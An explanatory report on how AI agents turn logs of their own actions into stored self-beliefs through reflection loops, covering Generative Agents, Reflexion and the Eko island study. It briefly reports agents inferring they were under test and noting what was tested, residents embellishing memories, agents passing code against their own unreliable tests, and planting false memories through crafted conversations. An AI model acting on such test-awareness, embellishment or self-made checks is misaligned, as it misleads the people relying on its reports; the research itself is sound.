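# How AI agents turn records of their own actions into beliefs about themselves

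## What a reflection loop does and what a self-model is

An AI agent is a language model run inside a program that lets it act, observe the results and act again. The program might give the model a web browser, a terminal or a character in a simulated town. Some agents also keep a log of what they have done. From time to time, the program shows the model part of that log and prompts it to draw general conclusions. It then includes those conclusions in the model's input (the prompt) for later decisions. Some of the conclusions are about the agent itself, such as what it is like, what it can do or why it failed at a task.

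A reflection is a general statement of this sort, which the model writes after rereading its log and the program stores for later use. The agent's self-model consists of the stored statements about itself and its situation that the program puts back into the prompt. Neither "self-model" nor "belief" implies anything about consciousness. For these agents, a belief is only a stored statement that later decisions can draw on.

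### Why the memory sits outside the model

Training sets a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn input text into output text. In an agent, these weights usually stay fixed after training, so the model carries nothing over from one call to the next. Beyond what it learned in training, it can use only what is in its context window, the limited stretch of text it can process at once. In *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) link this statelessness to agents repeating the same reasoning errors. They define agent memory as an external store that connects the fixed weights to a changing environment.

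A longer window only postpones the problem. Programs that run out of room summarise the older text, and each summary drops details that came up rarely. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), another survey, gives the example of a first-day instruction never to call the production database directly, which may remain after one round of summarising but be lost by the third. Models also pick up information from the middle of a long text less reliably than from its beginning or end. Du reports that task completion on MemoryArena, a benchmark whose tasks run over several sessions, fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when a model with only a long context replaced an agent with active memory.

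Designers of agent memory borrow the psychologist Endel Tulving's 1972 distinction between episodic memory, which holds events, and semantic memory, which holds general facts. Compressing many records into fewer, more general entries is called consolidation. In Du's example, three dated records of a user correcting a date format become the single fact that this user prefers the day written before the month.

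Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, gave each kind of memory its own file. Their agent, Eko, is an ordinary coding assistant (Claude Opus 4.7 in the main experiment) with a body on a simulated island and no assigned task. Every hour the program wiped Eko's context, leaving only its files. One file listed dated events, and Eko could add to it but not rewrite it. The other held knowledge and techniques. After each reset the program loaded the full knowledge file but only a one-line summary of each event. The template for the knowledge file also had a rule against dates and references to earlier sessions. This rule keeps the file tidy but removes provenance, the link from a general statement back to the records that support it.

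### The loop, step by step

Agents differ a good deal in the details, but a reflection loop has six steps.

1. Record. The program or the model writes an entry for each event, including the agent's own actions. Such an entry is an episodic record.
2. Trigger. A rule decides when the agent reflects: after a failure, at a fixed hour, or once enough important events have piled up. Eko's program asked for a memory update five minutes before each reset.
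3. Select. The program or the model picks the records to reread, since a long log will not fit into the window.
4. Write. The model reads the selection and produces general statements.
5. Store. The statements go into memory, either beside the old ones or in their place.
6. Retrieve. When a new decision comes up, the program puts some or all of the stored statements into the prompt.

The action that follows becomes a new record, and the loop starts over.

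Take an invented office agent that arranges meetings. Its log for one week, likewise invented, has six lines:

- Monday 09:10. Asked the booking service for a room for 12. Timeout.
- Monday 09:12. Sent the same request again. Timeout.
- Monday 09:20. Asked Dana, the office manager, to book the room. She did.
- Tuesday 14:05. Found two versions of a budget. Asked Dana which one to send.
- Wednesday 15:30. Asked the booking service for a room for 4. Booked.
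- Thursday 09:15. Asked for a room for 15. Timeout. Asked Dana, who booked it.

Suppose a third timeout triggers the reflection. On Thursday the program selects the five records about rooms and leaves out the budget. The model writes, "I cannot book rooms for large groups; Dana has to do it." The program stores the sentence and adds it to the prompt the next time someone needs a room.

The sentence fits the records, but so does the explanation that the service is overloaded at the start of the day. All three timeouts came shortly after nine in the morning, and the successful request came in the afternoon. The log doesn't show which explanation is right, yet the model picked one. Its conclusion also depends on which records the program shows it. If the program had shown only the failures and left out Wednesday's booking, the model might have concluded that the service does not work at all.

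### What the statements are about

The same six lines could yield quite different statements about the agent. All the examples in the table are invented.

| Subject | Possible reflection | Support in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Character | "I am careful and check before I act." | One question about a budget |
| Ability | "I cannot book rooms for large groups." | Three timeouts, all shortly after nine |
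| Cause of a failure | "The service rejects groups of more than ten." | Three timeouts, but no refusal |
| Values and limits | "I never send figures that nobody has approved." | One question about a budget |
| Situation | "Dana is testing how I cope with broken tools." | None |

The self-description is the part of a self-model that defines who the agent is. It consists of the agent's stated goals and its statements about its character, values and limits. These are the hardest parts of a self-model to check. One successful booking for twelve people would refute the claim about large groups, but it is hard to name a record that would refute "I am careful".

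Real agents have produced statements of these kinds. Generative Agents, a simulated town from 2023, derived beliefs about the character of one inhabitant, Klaus Mueller, from the events of his days. Reflexion, from the same year, had an agent write a diagnosis after each failed attempt. In early runs of Eko, agents formed beliefs about their situation without being asked. Cloos and colleagues saw them correctly infer from the surrounding file directories that they were subjects of an experiment, then write notes about what it was testing. The researchers ran later agents in a sealed environment that hid those directories.

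### Three questions to ask of a self-model

A stored statement can accurately describe the log, stay the same over time, and change what the agent does, but it may do some of these without the others.

Checking a statement against the log means looking for records that support it. The claim about large groups more or less passes, since every request for twelve or more people failed, but it can still be false of the booking service. The log can also be misleading, because the model often writes the records itself. Luo and colleagues point out that raw records already contain hallucinations, faulty logic and useless attempts. One Eko agent had celebrated a marathon of fifty juggling cycles. It later checked the timings, found them too short for real catches, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

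Drift is change in a stored self-model over time, and it can be a fault or a correction. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026), which adapts tests from the psychology of human memory, argues that a memory should be harder to change the more support it already has, but that strong, reliable evidence should still be able to revise it. If the office agent manages to book a room for twelve one afternoon, it should delete its sentence about large groups. A self-model that never changes may be accurate, or it may be closed to correction. Eko's agents rarely deleted anything they had written.

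The direct way to test whether a statement affects an agent's behaviour is to change the statement and watch what happens. Cloos and colleagues did this with the files of individual agents. They erased every mention of a technique for making new blocks, throwing the island's rock hard enough, from one agent's memory. The agent then averaged two towers instead of six across five one-hour runs, while its scores on three other tasks did not change. Another agent's file contained the false belief that placing blocks was not a reliable way to stack them and that the agent should throw them instead. After they removed this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers.

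Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, found much weaker effects in a far broader test covering four agent frameworks, 13 models and nine environments. They tampered separately with raw records of past successes and condensed lessons drawn from past attempts. Emptying the raw records or replacing them with irrelevant ones hurt performance on most tasks, but doing the same to the lessons usually changed little. In ReasoningBank, a framework that gives the agent only condensed lessons, success rates fell when the researchers removed the lessons entirely, but hardly moved when they replaced them with unrelated advice or strings of meaningless symbols. Having some text in place of the lessons seems to have mattered more than its content.

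The two results are compatible. Eko's notes described exact techniques for a world that no model had seen in training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their agents were unaffected because the lessons were too vague to guide action, the models gave more weight to the immediate context than to retrieved text, and the models could already solve the tasks from their training. Statements about character tend to be vague, and a trained model already has habits for most situations, so there is some reason to expect that "I am careful" will steer an agent less than a recipe for making blocks. But neither experiment edited a character statement that an agent had drawn from its own log.

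### Why the description, the behaviour and the training can disagree

An agent's self-description is one passage in a prompt that also contains the task, the latest tool output and perhaps a user's message. The model's weights determine how the agent acts on the whole prompt, and training shaped how it responds to tasks and users long before the self-description was written. Editing the file that contains the self-description does not change the weights. An agent can therefore be described as cautious in its file, have a trained tendency to finish quickly, and act sometimes on one and sometimes on the other.

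Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, measured how closely language models' descriptions of themselves match their conduct. They gave twelve models personality questionnaires and behavioural tasks. To test sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user's opinion, they recorded each model's answer to a moral dilemma, then presented the dilemma again with a user's opposing view attached. A prompt telling the model to be agreeable sharply raised its self-reported agreeableness (a regression coefficient of 3.95) but had no statistically significant effect on sycophancy (0.03). Only about 24% of the links between questionnaire traits and task behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction found in human studies, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

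These models are now old; the best known were GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The largest Qwen model already matched the human pattern in 82% of cases, so the gap may be narrower in current systems. The experiment also used descriptions the researchers wrote, rather than ones an agent had worked out from its own history.

Stored text can also override a model's own correct answer. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memory had come to associate the word "Tuesday" with doubling. When an arithmetic problem mentioned Tuesday, the agent recognised on its own that the right answer was 61, but still doubled it and answered 122. This is a single case study about arithmetic, but it shows that a capable model won't always ignore a bad memory.

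### How a wrong reflection produces its own evidence

On the following Monday, someone asks the invented office agent for a room for twelve. The prompt contains the sentence about large groups, so the agent writes to Dana without trying the booking service, and Dana books the room. The log now contains one more large booking that went through Dana and nothing new about the service. At the next reflection, the false belief looks a little better supported.

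Du calls this self-reinforcing error and considers it the central risk of reflective memory. The survey's own example is an agent that wrongly concludes that a certain software interface always returns errors when called with a certain parameter. From then on the agent avoids the call, and it never collects the evidence that would overturn the conclusion. The cause lies in the structure of the loop, which Du writes as two equations:

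a_t = π(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)

M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)

At step t, the model π chooses an action a based on the current input x, the goals g, and what the retrieval function R returns from the memory M. The update function U then computes the next memory from the old memory, the input, the action, the feedback o from the environment, and any reward r. Memory influences the action, and the action determines what feedback there is to store, since the agent gets no feedback from calls it doesn't make.

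Unlike an ordinary hallucination, which affects one answer, a false reflection stays in memory, and the agent keeps acting on it over many attempts, as *Honest Lying* (2026) stresses. The harm therefore grows the longer the agent runs. Du worries most about agents that run for weeks and make thousands of decisions influenced by one bad entry. Luo and colleagues cite research in which errors spread through a memory that grows without restriction.

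False beliefs of the form "I cannot" are especially hard to correct, because they lead the agent to avoid the attempts that would refute them. A false "I can" leads to an attempt, and the failure is logged, though the next reflection may not take it into account.

None of the six steps makes an agent retry something it has recorded as impossible, but sometimes an agent does so by chance and breaks the circle. One Eko agent had recorded as a fact that the island's rock could not be placed. It later tried anyway, at a greater height, and the placement worked. Within the hour, the agent had used the rock to climb to the highest point on the island.

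Du lists measures that might help: checking reflections against outside facts, lowering confidence in a belief the longer it goes unconfirmed, challenging stored beliefs with counterexamples, and deleting beliefs that nobody has validated within a set period. Another proposal requires each reflection to cite the records it is based on. This restores provenance and gives a human reviewer something to check, but Du concedes that the cited records may be unrepresentative. For example, the office agent could support its claim about large groups by citing three real timeouts that all occurred shortly after nine.

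## Generative Agents: beliefs about character drawn from daily events

The now familiar form of the reflection loop comes from *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which simulated a town called Smallville with 25 agents, each playing one resident. All of them ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT that is very weak by current standards. The researchers wanted characters for games and social simulations that would stay believable over days, because a language model on its own could only play a character from one moment to the next. Simulating two days of game time took several real days and cost thousands of dollars in model fees.

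Every resident began with a paragraph that the researchers had written about its job, tastes and relationships. John Lin's paragraph made him a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people and thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man. The program split the paragraph at its semicolons and stored each piece as a memory. The residents therefore had beliefs about themselves before they had done anything, and Park and colleagues expected those beliefs to evolve as new records piled up. (Names like John and Klaus are shorthand here for the agents that play them.)

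### The memory stream and the retrieval score

Park and colleagues call the log the memory stream. It is a list of entries in plain English, each with the times it was created and last retrieved. The basic kind of entry is an observation, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries" or "The refrigerator is empty". A resident's own actions go into the same list as its neighbours' actions, the state of nearby objects, and the resident's reflections and plans.

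Summarising the whole memory stream to fit it into a prompt produces bland answers. Park and colleagues asked Isabella, who works at the town's cafe, what she was passionate about. When the model was given a summary of all her experiences, its answer included collaborations on events and keeping the cafe clean. Its answer from a few well-chosen memories included making people feel welcome and the Valentine's Day party she was planning.

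To choose those memories, the program scores every entry on three measures:

- Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the entry.
- Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10. The model assigns it when the program creates the entry, following a prompt that puts brushing teeth at 1 and a break-up at 10. Cleaning up a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8.
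- Relevance measures how close the entry is in meaning to a query, such as a question or a description of the current situation. The program turns both texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and takes the cosine similarity between them.

The program rescales each measure so that the lowest value among the entries becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then adds them up:

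score = α_recency · recency + α_importance · importance + α_relevance · relevance

Park and colleagues set all three weights (the α's) to 1, so scores run from 0 to 3. The prompt includes as many of the highest-scoring entries as will fit.

Suppose Klaus Mueller, a student at the local college, has only three entries in his memory stream, and the query is "What topic is Klaus Mueller passionate about?" The entries below resemble ones in the paper, but their hours, ratings and similarities are invented.

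| Entry | Hours since last retrieval | Recency (raw, scaled) | Importance (raw, scaled) | Relevance (raw, scaled) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A library desk is unoccupied | 1 | 0.995, 1.00 | 1, 0.00 | 0.30, 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Klaus talks to a librarian about his research | 5 | 0.975, 0.82 | 5, 1.00 | 0.70, 0.80 | 2.62 |
| Klaus reads a book on gentrification | 24 | 0.887, 0.00 | 4, 0.75 | 0.80, 1.00 | 1.75 |

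The librarian entry has a raw recency of 0.995⁵ = 0.975, which scales to (0.975 − 0.887) / (0.995 − 0.887), or about 0.82. Adding 1.00 for importance and 0.80 for relevance gives 2.62, so this entry goes into the prompt first.

Before scaling, recency decays slowly. An entry that the program never retrieves takes almost six days to lose half its recency, and still has 79% of it after 48 hours, the full length of the simulation. But the program stretches the differences between entries to the full range, so the day-old book entry scores a whole point lower on recency than the desk entry. Retrieving an entry also restarts its decay, so a belief that the program has just used scores higher the next time, whether or not it is true.

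### From library visits to "dedicated to his research"

The program starts a reflection when the importance ratings of the latest events add up to more than 150. Suppose that since his last reflection, Klaus has gathered 50 routine entries rated 2 each and eight conversations about his paper rated 5 each, for a total of 140. A friend then invites him to a party, and the model rates the invitation 8, which raises the total to 148. The next routine entry brings it to exactly 150, which is not enough, and the one after that brings it to 152 and starts the reflection.

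Residents of Smallville reflected two or three times a day. A dull stretch takes longer to reach the threshold than a dramatic one, since 76 entries rated 2 are needed to pass 150, but only 19 entries rated 8. The rule doesn't check whether anything has gone wrong, so a resident whose beliefs clash with what it sees reflects no sooner than one whose beliefs fit, unless the model rates the clash as important.

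When reflection is triggered, the program shows the model the 100 most recent entries and requests the three most salient high-level questions that those entries could answer. For Klaus, the model's questions included what topic he is passionate about and what his relationship with Maria Lopez is. The program uses each question to retrieve matching entries, which may include older reflections. It numbers them, puts them under the heading "Statements about Klaus Mueller" and prompts the model for five high-level insights, each followed by the numbers of the entries that support it. The program then adds the insights to the memory stream as new entries, with pointers to the evidence.

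*The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents* (Feng, Feng and Qin, 2023) describes reflection as two summaries in a row. The model first reduces 100 entries to three questions, then writes a second summary, a set of insights that cite their sources. An entry that matches none of the questions is unlikely to influence the insights. The questions also determine whom the reflection is about. Klaus forms beliefs about himself the same way he forms beliefs about Maria, and a round of reflection may produce none about himself.

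The paper's main example of a belief about character concerns Klaus Mueller. His memory stream contains observations such as "Klaus Mueller is reading a book on gentrification" and a conversation with a librarian about his research project. The model generated the reflection "Klaus Mueller enjoys reading a book on gentrification", presumably from observations like the first. In a later round, this reflection was statement 2 on the numbered list, after "Klaus Mueller is writing a research paper". The model inferred from that list that Klaus "is dedicated to his research on gentrification (because of 1, 2, 8, 15)".

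Park and colleagues draw an agent's observations and reflections as a tree. Observations are the leaves, reflections sit above them, and reflections on other reflections sit higher still and are more abstract. The tree for the agent Klaus leads to the belief that he is highly dedicated to his research.

Each inference in the tree goes slightly beyond the entries it is based on. The model inferred enjoyment from reading, then used that enjoyment as part of its evidence for dedication. The pointers let readers trace these steps, so Smallville already had the provenance that Du lists among the remedies for false reflections. But the numbered list gives earlier inferences the same status as observed events, and the model can cite either. The model must also produce five insights however thin the evidence is, and the prompt has no instruction to look for entries that count against them.

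The reflections did make some answers more sensible. When asked which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with, Klaus without reflections chose Wolfgang, the dorm neighbour he ran into most often but barely talked to. With reflections, he chose Maria, who was also absorbed in research. In Park and colleagues' sample interview, he was asked a similar question and chose a different student, Ayesha Khan, again because of research, which they had discussed.

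### How the character summary steers the day

A resident's belief about itself can reach a decision in two ways. The program may retrieve the reflection like any other memory, or the belief may enter a standing summary of the resident's character. Park and colleagues describe how they make this summary in an appendix. The program runs three queries against the memory stream, here for Eddy Lin, John's son and a music student:

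1. "Eddy Lin's core characteristics"
2. "Eddy Lin's current daily occupation"
3. "Eddy Lin's feeling about his recent progress in life"

For each query, the model condenses the retrieved entries into a short description. The program joins the three descriptions to Eddy's name, age and innate traits ("friendly, outgoing, hospitable"), which are given rather than drawn from memory. The resulting paragraph describes a student who loves exploring musical styles, is excited about his new composition and wants to spend more hours on it. Under this report's definitions, the whole paragraph is Eddy's self-description.

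Because so many prompts include the summary, the program saves a copy and updates it only at regular intervals. The prompt for planning Eddy's day starts with the summary, followed by an account of the day before. The model then drafts five to eight blocks of activity, which later prompts break down into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. When a resident notices something, the prompt for deciding whether to react also starts with the resident's summary, as does the prompt for what to say if a conversation follows. The summary therefore influences almost everything the resident does until the next update. Unlike the reflections, the summaries shown in the paper cite no entries.

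This arrangement creates a feedback loop for Klaus. If his summary describes a dedicated researcher, the model is likely to plan a day of research. In the paper's example plan, he spends 180 minutes at his dorm desk reading and taking notes. The program records those hours, which become new evidence of his dedication in the next reflection.

The invented office agent in the previous section was in a similar circle, but its belief was about a booking service outside its memory, so checking the service could prove the belief wrong. Klaus exists only in the agent's records and behaviour. One can check "dedicated to his research" against how he spends his time, but the model decides how he spends it partly from the summary that describes him that way. The researchers had also given him an occupation in their opening paragraph, before the first entry in his records. The loop may therefore have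 mostly elaborated a character they had already written. Park and colleagues did not run the town with altered or missing self-descriptions, so the size of the effect on behaviour is unknown.

### What the hundred raters judged

To test the design, Park and colleagues asked residents 25 questions at the end of the two days, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions to unexpected events, and reflections. Four versions of the program answered each question: the full system, one without reflections, one without reflections or plans, and one without access to the memory stream. As a human baseline, a crowdworker watched a replay of the resident's life, inspected its memory stream, and answered in character.

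The researchers then recruited 100 other people as raters. Each watched a replay of one resident's life and could read everything in its memory stream. The rater then ranked all five answers to one question from each category, from most to least believable. Park and colleagues converted the rankings into TrueSkill ratings, which are similar to the Elo ratings used in chess but can handle more than two competitors.

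| Source of the answers | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No memory stream | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version with no memory stream. The full system scored about three points higher than the version without reflections. Under TrueSkill's usual default settings, that gap means the full system's answer would beat the other version's about 69% of the time.

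Park and colleagues also report a gap of eight standard deviations between the full system and the version without memory. The standard deviation in a TrueSkill rating expresses uncertainty about the rating, which shrinks as more comparisons come in. The size of the gap therefore reflects how reliable the ranking is more than how much better the full system's answers were.

The raters ranked answers by how believable they were, not by whether they were true. When the researchers asked Maria what she might give Wolfgang for his birthday, she said without reflections that she did not know what he liked, despite many conversations with him. With reflections, she suggested books or software for mathematical music composition. The second answer makes better use of her memories, and it is also more fluent and specific. Raters could have caught a wrong answer by reading the memory stream, but since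 they were told to rank believability, they might well have placed a confident mistake above an honest "I don't know".

The comparison also can't show that the residents' beliefs about their own character made them more believable. Removing reflections took away Maria's beliefs about Wolfgang along with her beliefs about herself, and the paper gives one overall rating for each version rather than a rating for each type of question.

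The full system ran the town for the two days and gathered all the memories. The researchers created the weaker versions by blocking access to some of those memories, only during the interviews. They chose this design because separate runs would have diverged and become hard to compare. They argue that it probably understates the differences between versions, since a resident without reflections would have behaved differently and collected other memories. That seems right for the interviews, but the study tested only what reflections contribute to an answer and did not measure their effect on two days of behaviour.

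Park and colleagues did check other facts against the log. At the start, only Isabella knew about her party and only Sam Moore knew that he was running for mayor. By the end of the run, 13 residents knew about the party and eight knew about Sam's candidacy. The researchers found the conversation behind each of these claims. They also judged that six of 453 answers about whether one resident knew another were made up. These checks covered events and acquaintances, and the paper reports none for statements such as "dedicated to his research".

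Some residents' statements about the party also didn't match what they did. Of the 12 residents who had heard about it from Isabella or others, five came. In interviews, three of the seven absentees cited a scheduling conflict. The other four said they were interested in going, but they had made no plan to attend that day.

### Embellished memories and borrowed interests

Park and colleagues rarely saw a resident invent an experience outright. More often, residents failed to recall something or embellished what they did recall. Rajiv Patel said he hadn't been following the election closely, although he had heard about Sam's candidacy. Tom Moreno remembered that he had to discuss the election with Isabella at her party but was not sure there was a party, because the program had retrieved his memory of the planned discussion and not his memory of the party itself.

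Isabella knew that Sam was running for office, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, though the two had never discussed one. Yuriko Yamamoto said that her neighbour, Adam Smith, had written *Wealth of Nations*. The model had filled a gap with what it learned in training about the eighteenth-century economist of the same name.

These additions appeared in answers to interviewers, and the paper does not trace any of them into a stored reflection. But the architecture would allow this, because residents record their conversations. An invented detail that one resident tells another can become an observation in the listener's memory stream and later support an insight. Park and colleagues warn that someone could do this deliberately, using a carefully built conversation to convince an agent of an event that never happened.

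Isabella's description of her own interests also changed. While she planned the party, other residents suggested events that did not fit her character, such as a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, but she rarely turned one down. The researchers report that her neighbours' interests shaped her own over time. When asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it and had also been exploring ways to promote creativity and innovation in her community.

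Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a language model follow instructions and respond helpfully, made the residents polite and overly cooperative. On this account, the model has Isabella agree to a suggestion because of a habit of agreeing that comes from its weights. The effect lasts because the program records the conversation in her memory stream, and later prompts include memories of her taking an interest in Shakespeare.

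This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is slight. The researchers describe the effect only as possible, and they did not compare the model with one that lacked instruction tuning. Their question about literature was also leading. A model that tends to agree might have said yes even with no memories, and the paper does not report what Isabella would have answered on the first morning. Her remark about creativity and innovation, which nobody had asked about, is somewhat better evidence that her memories influenced her answer.

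Klaus's interview contains hints of the same thing, though Park and colleagues do not discuss them. After two days, he still introduced himself as a sociology student working on gentrification. But when they asked what inspired him most, he named "local politics, medication development, and mathematical patterns in nature". Sam was running for mayor, John worked in a pharmacy and Wolfgang composed music from mathematics. Klaus also mentioned two neighbours' art, then tied it back to gentrification. His interests had apparently grown to include those of his neighbours.

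It is hard to say whether this kind of drift is a fault. People also pick up interests from their friends, and a log full of conversations about literature is some evidence that Isabella likes it. Park and colleagues count the drift as an error because it did not fit the character they had given her. A user could change a resident much more, and faster, by speaking as its "inner voice". When a user told John that he was going to run against Sam in the election, John decided to run and told his wife and son.

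### What later systems kept and changed

Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko (2026) write in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* that most retrieval-based memories still use the Generative Agents retrieval score, and that nearly everything since has refined or replaced one of its parts. Mesa-LLM, a library for building simulations, keeps the score's 0.995 decay and rescaling but does not yet have embedding-based relevance (*Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*).

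*Measure Before You Manage* (2026) adapts the score for a coding agent, changing the weights to 0.5 for recency, 3 for relevance and 2 for importance. With these weights, Klaus's day-old book entry would almost close the gap, scoring 4.50 against 4.81 for the librarian. In the coding agent's prompt, importance means how useful an entry will be for later software work, whereas in Smallville's it meant how poignant the entry was. The coding agent's designers left out reflection.

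An entry's importance rating in Smallville also never changes, even if the entry later proves useless. *MEMOIR* (2026) instead updates the importance weight as the agent uses its memories. MemoryBank, which *REMORA* (2026) describes as a successor to Generative Agents, added an evolving portrait of the user and a forgetting schedule modelled on human memory. *MicroVerse* (2026), whose agents can revise their stated values, uses the same trigger as Generative Agents, a running total of importance, with thresholds of 40, 80 and 150.

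Reflections may have less influence than their place in the design suggests. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compares several types of agent memory, including one built on Generative Agents. The retrieval logs show that this memory mostly returned observations word for word, and reflections less often. If the same was true in Smallville, beliefs about character probably reached decisions mainly through the cached summary, since the summary's first query is for a resident's core characteristics.

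Two later designs tie reflection more closely to behaviour. In *Metacognition is all you need?*, Toy, Tabor and MacAdam (2024) kept many of the Smallville modules but had each agent regularly score its progress towards its goals and write down a reason. The agent stores this assessment as a memory, and when progress is too slow, the program asks the model how the agent could do better. An agent can therefore reconsider its strategy when it is doing badly, which the Smallville trigger could not detect. The evidence that this helps is weak because the researchers ran each scenario only three times and relied on a language model to judge the results.

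In the *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026), reflection changes numerical settings that govern how an agent behaves. Agents that started out identical diverged, and in interviews they described themselves differently, in ways that matched their settings. Control agents, whose reflections did not change the settings, all described themselves as moderate on everything and could not name a stable trait. The model was given each agent's settings when it answered, so the match is not surprising. Klaus had no such settings, so the model had to infer his character from what he had been doing.

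## Reflexion: written diagnoses of an agent's own failures

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that, unlike the residents of Smallville, reflects only when it fails. After a failed attempt at a task, it writes an explanation of what went wrong and reads it before trying again. The researchers mostly used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now long outdated, but the method is still a standard baseline.

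Shinn and colleagues call Reflexion "verbal reinforcement learning". Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely, which takes many examples and a lot of computation. Reflexion changes only the text in the prompt.

### The loop

Reflexion has three components. The actor is a language model that attempts the task. The evaluator scores the attempt, and it can be another language model, a hand-written rule or a comparison with the correct answer. The self-reflection model is a language model that writes the diagnosis. They work together as follows:

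1. The actor attempts the task. This produces a trajectory, τ_t, which lists its thoughts, its actions and what it observed in trial t.
2. The evaluator turns the trajectory into a score, r_t = M_e(τ_t). Often the score means only "success" or "failure".
3. If the attempt succeeded, the loop ends. Otherwise the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier diagnoses, and writes a new diagnosis, sr_t.
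4. The program adds sr_t to memory. Memory holds only one to three diagnoses, so the oldest drops out when it is full.
5. The program resets the task, and the actor starts again with the diagnoses in its prompt.

Step 3 is the hardest because the only feedback may be that a run of thirty actions failed, and the self-reflection model must identify which action caused the failure. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

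### A mug and a desk lamp

ALFWorld is a set of household tasks in a text-only simulation. In one of Shinn and colleagues' examples, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On its first trial, it searches the drawers and then goes to desk 1, where it sees a mug and a lamp. It picks up the mug and starts looking for a lamp. At desk 2 it sees an alarm clock, a bowl, another mug and two pencils. It still writes that it has found a desk lamp and tries twice to use it. Both times it gets the reply "Nothing happens", and the trial fails.

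In its reflection, the agent blames the order of its search: "I should have looked for the desklamp first, then looked for the mug." It also notes that the lamp was on desk 1 and plans to go there next. On the second trial, it goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds.

Shinn and colleagues present this as a corrected mistake, but the agent took the mug first on both trials. The first trial failed because the agent tried to use a lamp at a desk that did not have one, which the reflection never mentions. The second probably succeeded because of the note about where the lamp was.

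One question-answering example in the Reflexion paper has a similar mismatch. The question asks which role an actor from the film *Grown-Ups* played in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!*. The agent first looked up Gorden Kaye, who was not in the film, and answered with his role. On the retry, it looked up Sam Kelly, who was in the film, and answered correctly. Yet the accompanying reflection says that the agent should have searched for Gorden Kaye. A successful retry is therefore weak evidence that the diagnosis was correct.

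### A self-model that lasts for one task

The resulting self-model is a few first-person sentences about why an attempt failed and what to do next. Later versions of the prompt state the self-model's narrow purpose explicitly. The prompt in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), which used Reflexion with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a baseline, asks for at most five sentences, to be read before the next attempt at the same task.

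Klaus Mueller's belief that he was dedicated to his research described him in general and could affect what he did on any later day. The Reflexion agent's note about the lamp covers only one search of one room. It is useless once the task ends, and newer notes replace it if the agent keeps failing. An agent that misread the contents of a desk in ten different tasks would write ten separate notes, and nothing in the loop would combine them into a general belief such as "I tend to see objects that aren't there".

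These notes are short-lived, which limits both the damage a bad one can do and what the agent can learn. Gupta, Kirtania and colleagues (2024), in *METAREFLECTION*, point out that Reflexion needs several attempts at the same task and does not carry its lessons over to similar new ones. Their own system merges reflections from many training tasks into a lasting list of instructions, such as including a person's profession when searching for them. The system tests each new version of the list on a sample of tasks and returns to the old one if the new one does no better. These instructions are still about how to do the work, not about the agent's character.

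### The original results

Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on household tasks, questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA), and short programming problems (HumanEval and MBPP).

| Test | Model | How the agent learned that it had failed | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 tasks | GPT-3 | No report of completion; a rule stopped repetitive or long attempts | 22 points lower | 130 tasks (97%) |
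| HotpotQA, 100 questions, with search | GPT-4 | Comparison with the correct answer | 39% | 51% |
| HotpotQA, relevant text supplied | GPT-4 | Comparison with the correct answer | 68% | 80% |
| HumanEval, Python | GPT-4 | Tests that the agent wrote itself | 80% | 91% |
| MBPP, Python | GPT-4 | Tests that the agent wrote itself | 80% | 77% |

The ALFWorld figure is the total after 12 consecutive trials. The comparison agent could also start over, but it wrote no reflections and stopped improving after six or seven trials. On HumanEval, the baseline agent had only one attempt, so some of the 11-point gain may come from having more chances.

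The HotpotQA gains ranged from 12 to 25 points depending on the model and setup. Shinn and colleagues also tested whether the agent could do as well by rereading its last trajectory without a written diagnosis. Adding the written reflection raised accuracy by 8 points over rereading alone. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the diagnosis itself helps, though the difference was eight questions out of 100.

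Reflexion did worse than plain GPT-4 on MBPP because the agent's own tests were unreliable. When a program passed all of them, it was still wrong about 16% of the time, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. In those cases, the agent submitted the faulty program without reflecting on it. Reflexion also did not significantly improve performance on WebShop, a simulated online store, and the researchers stopped after four trials because the agent was not writing useful reflections.

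### The dispute over outside feedback

On HotpotQA, the program compared each answer with the correct one and let the agent try again only if its answer was wrong. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) objects that gains of this kind do not show that a model can correct itself. Because the agent never revises an answer that is already right, retrying cannot lower its accuracy. The method also requires having the correct answer already, which leaves little reason to ask a model for it.

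An example in the appendix to *Reflexion* shows that the feedback signal can reveal the correct answer. The agent is asked whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been in more bands. It answers Doherty and learns that this is wrong, which leaves Craig as the only possible answer. On the next trial it counts seven bands for each man, but concludes that Craig has been in more and is marked correct.

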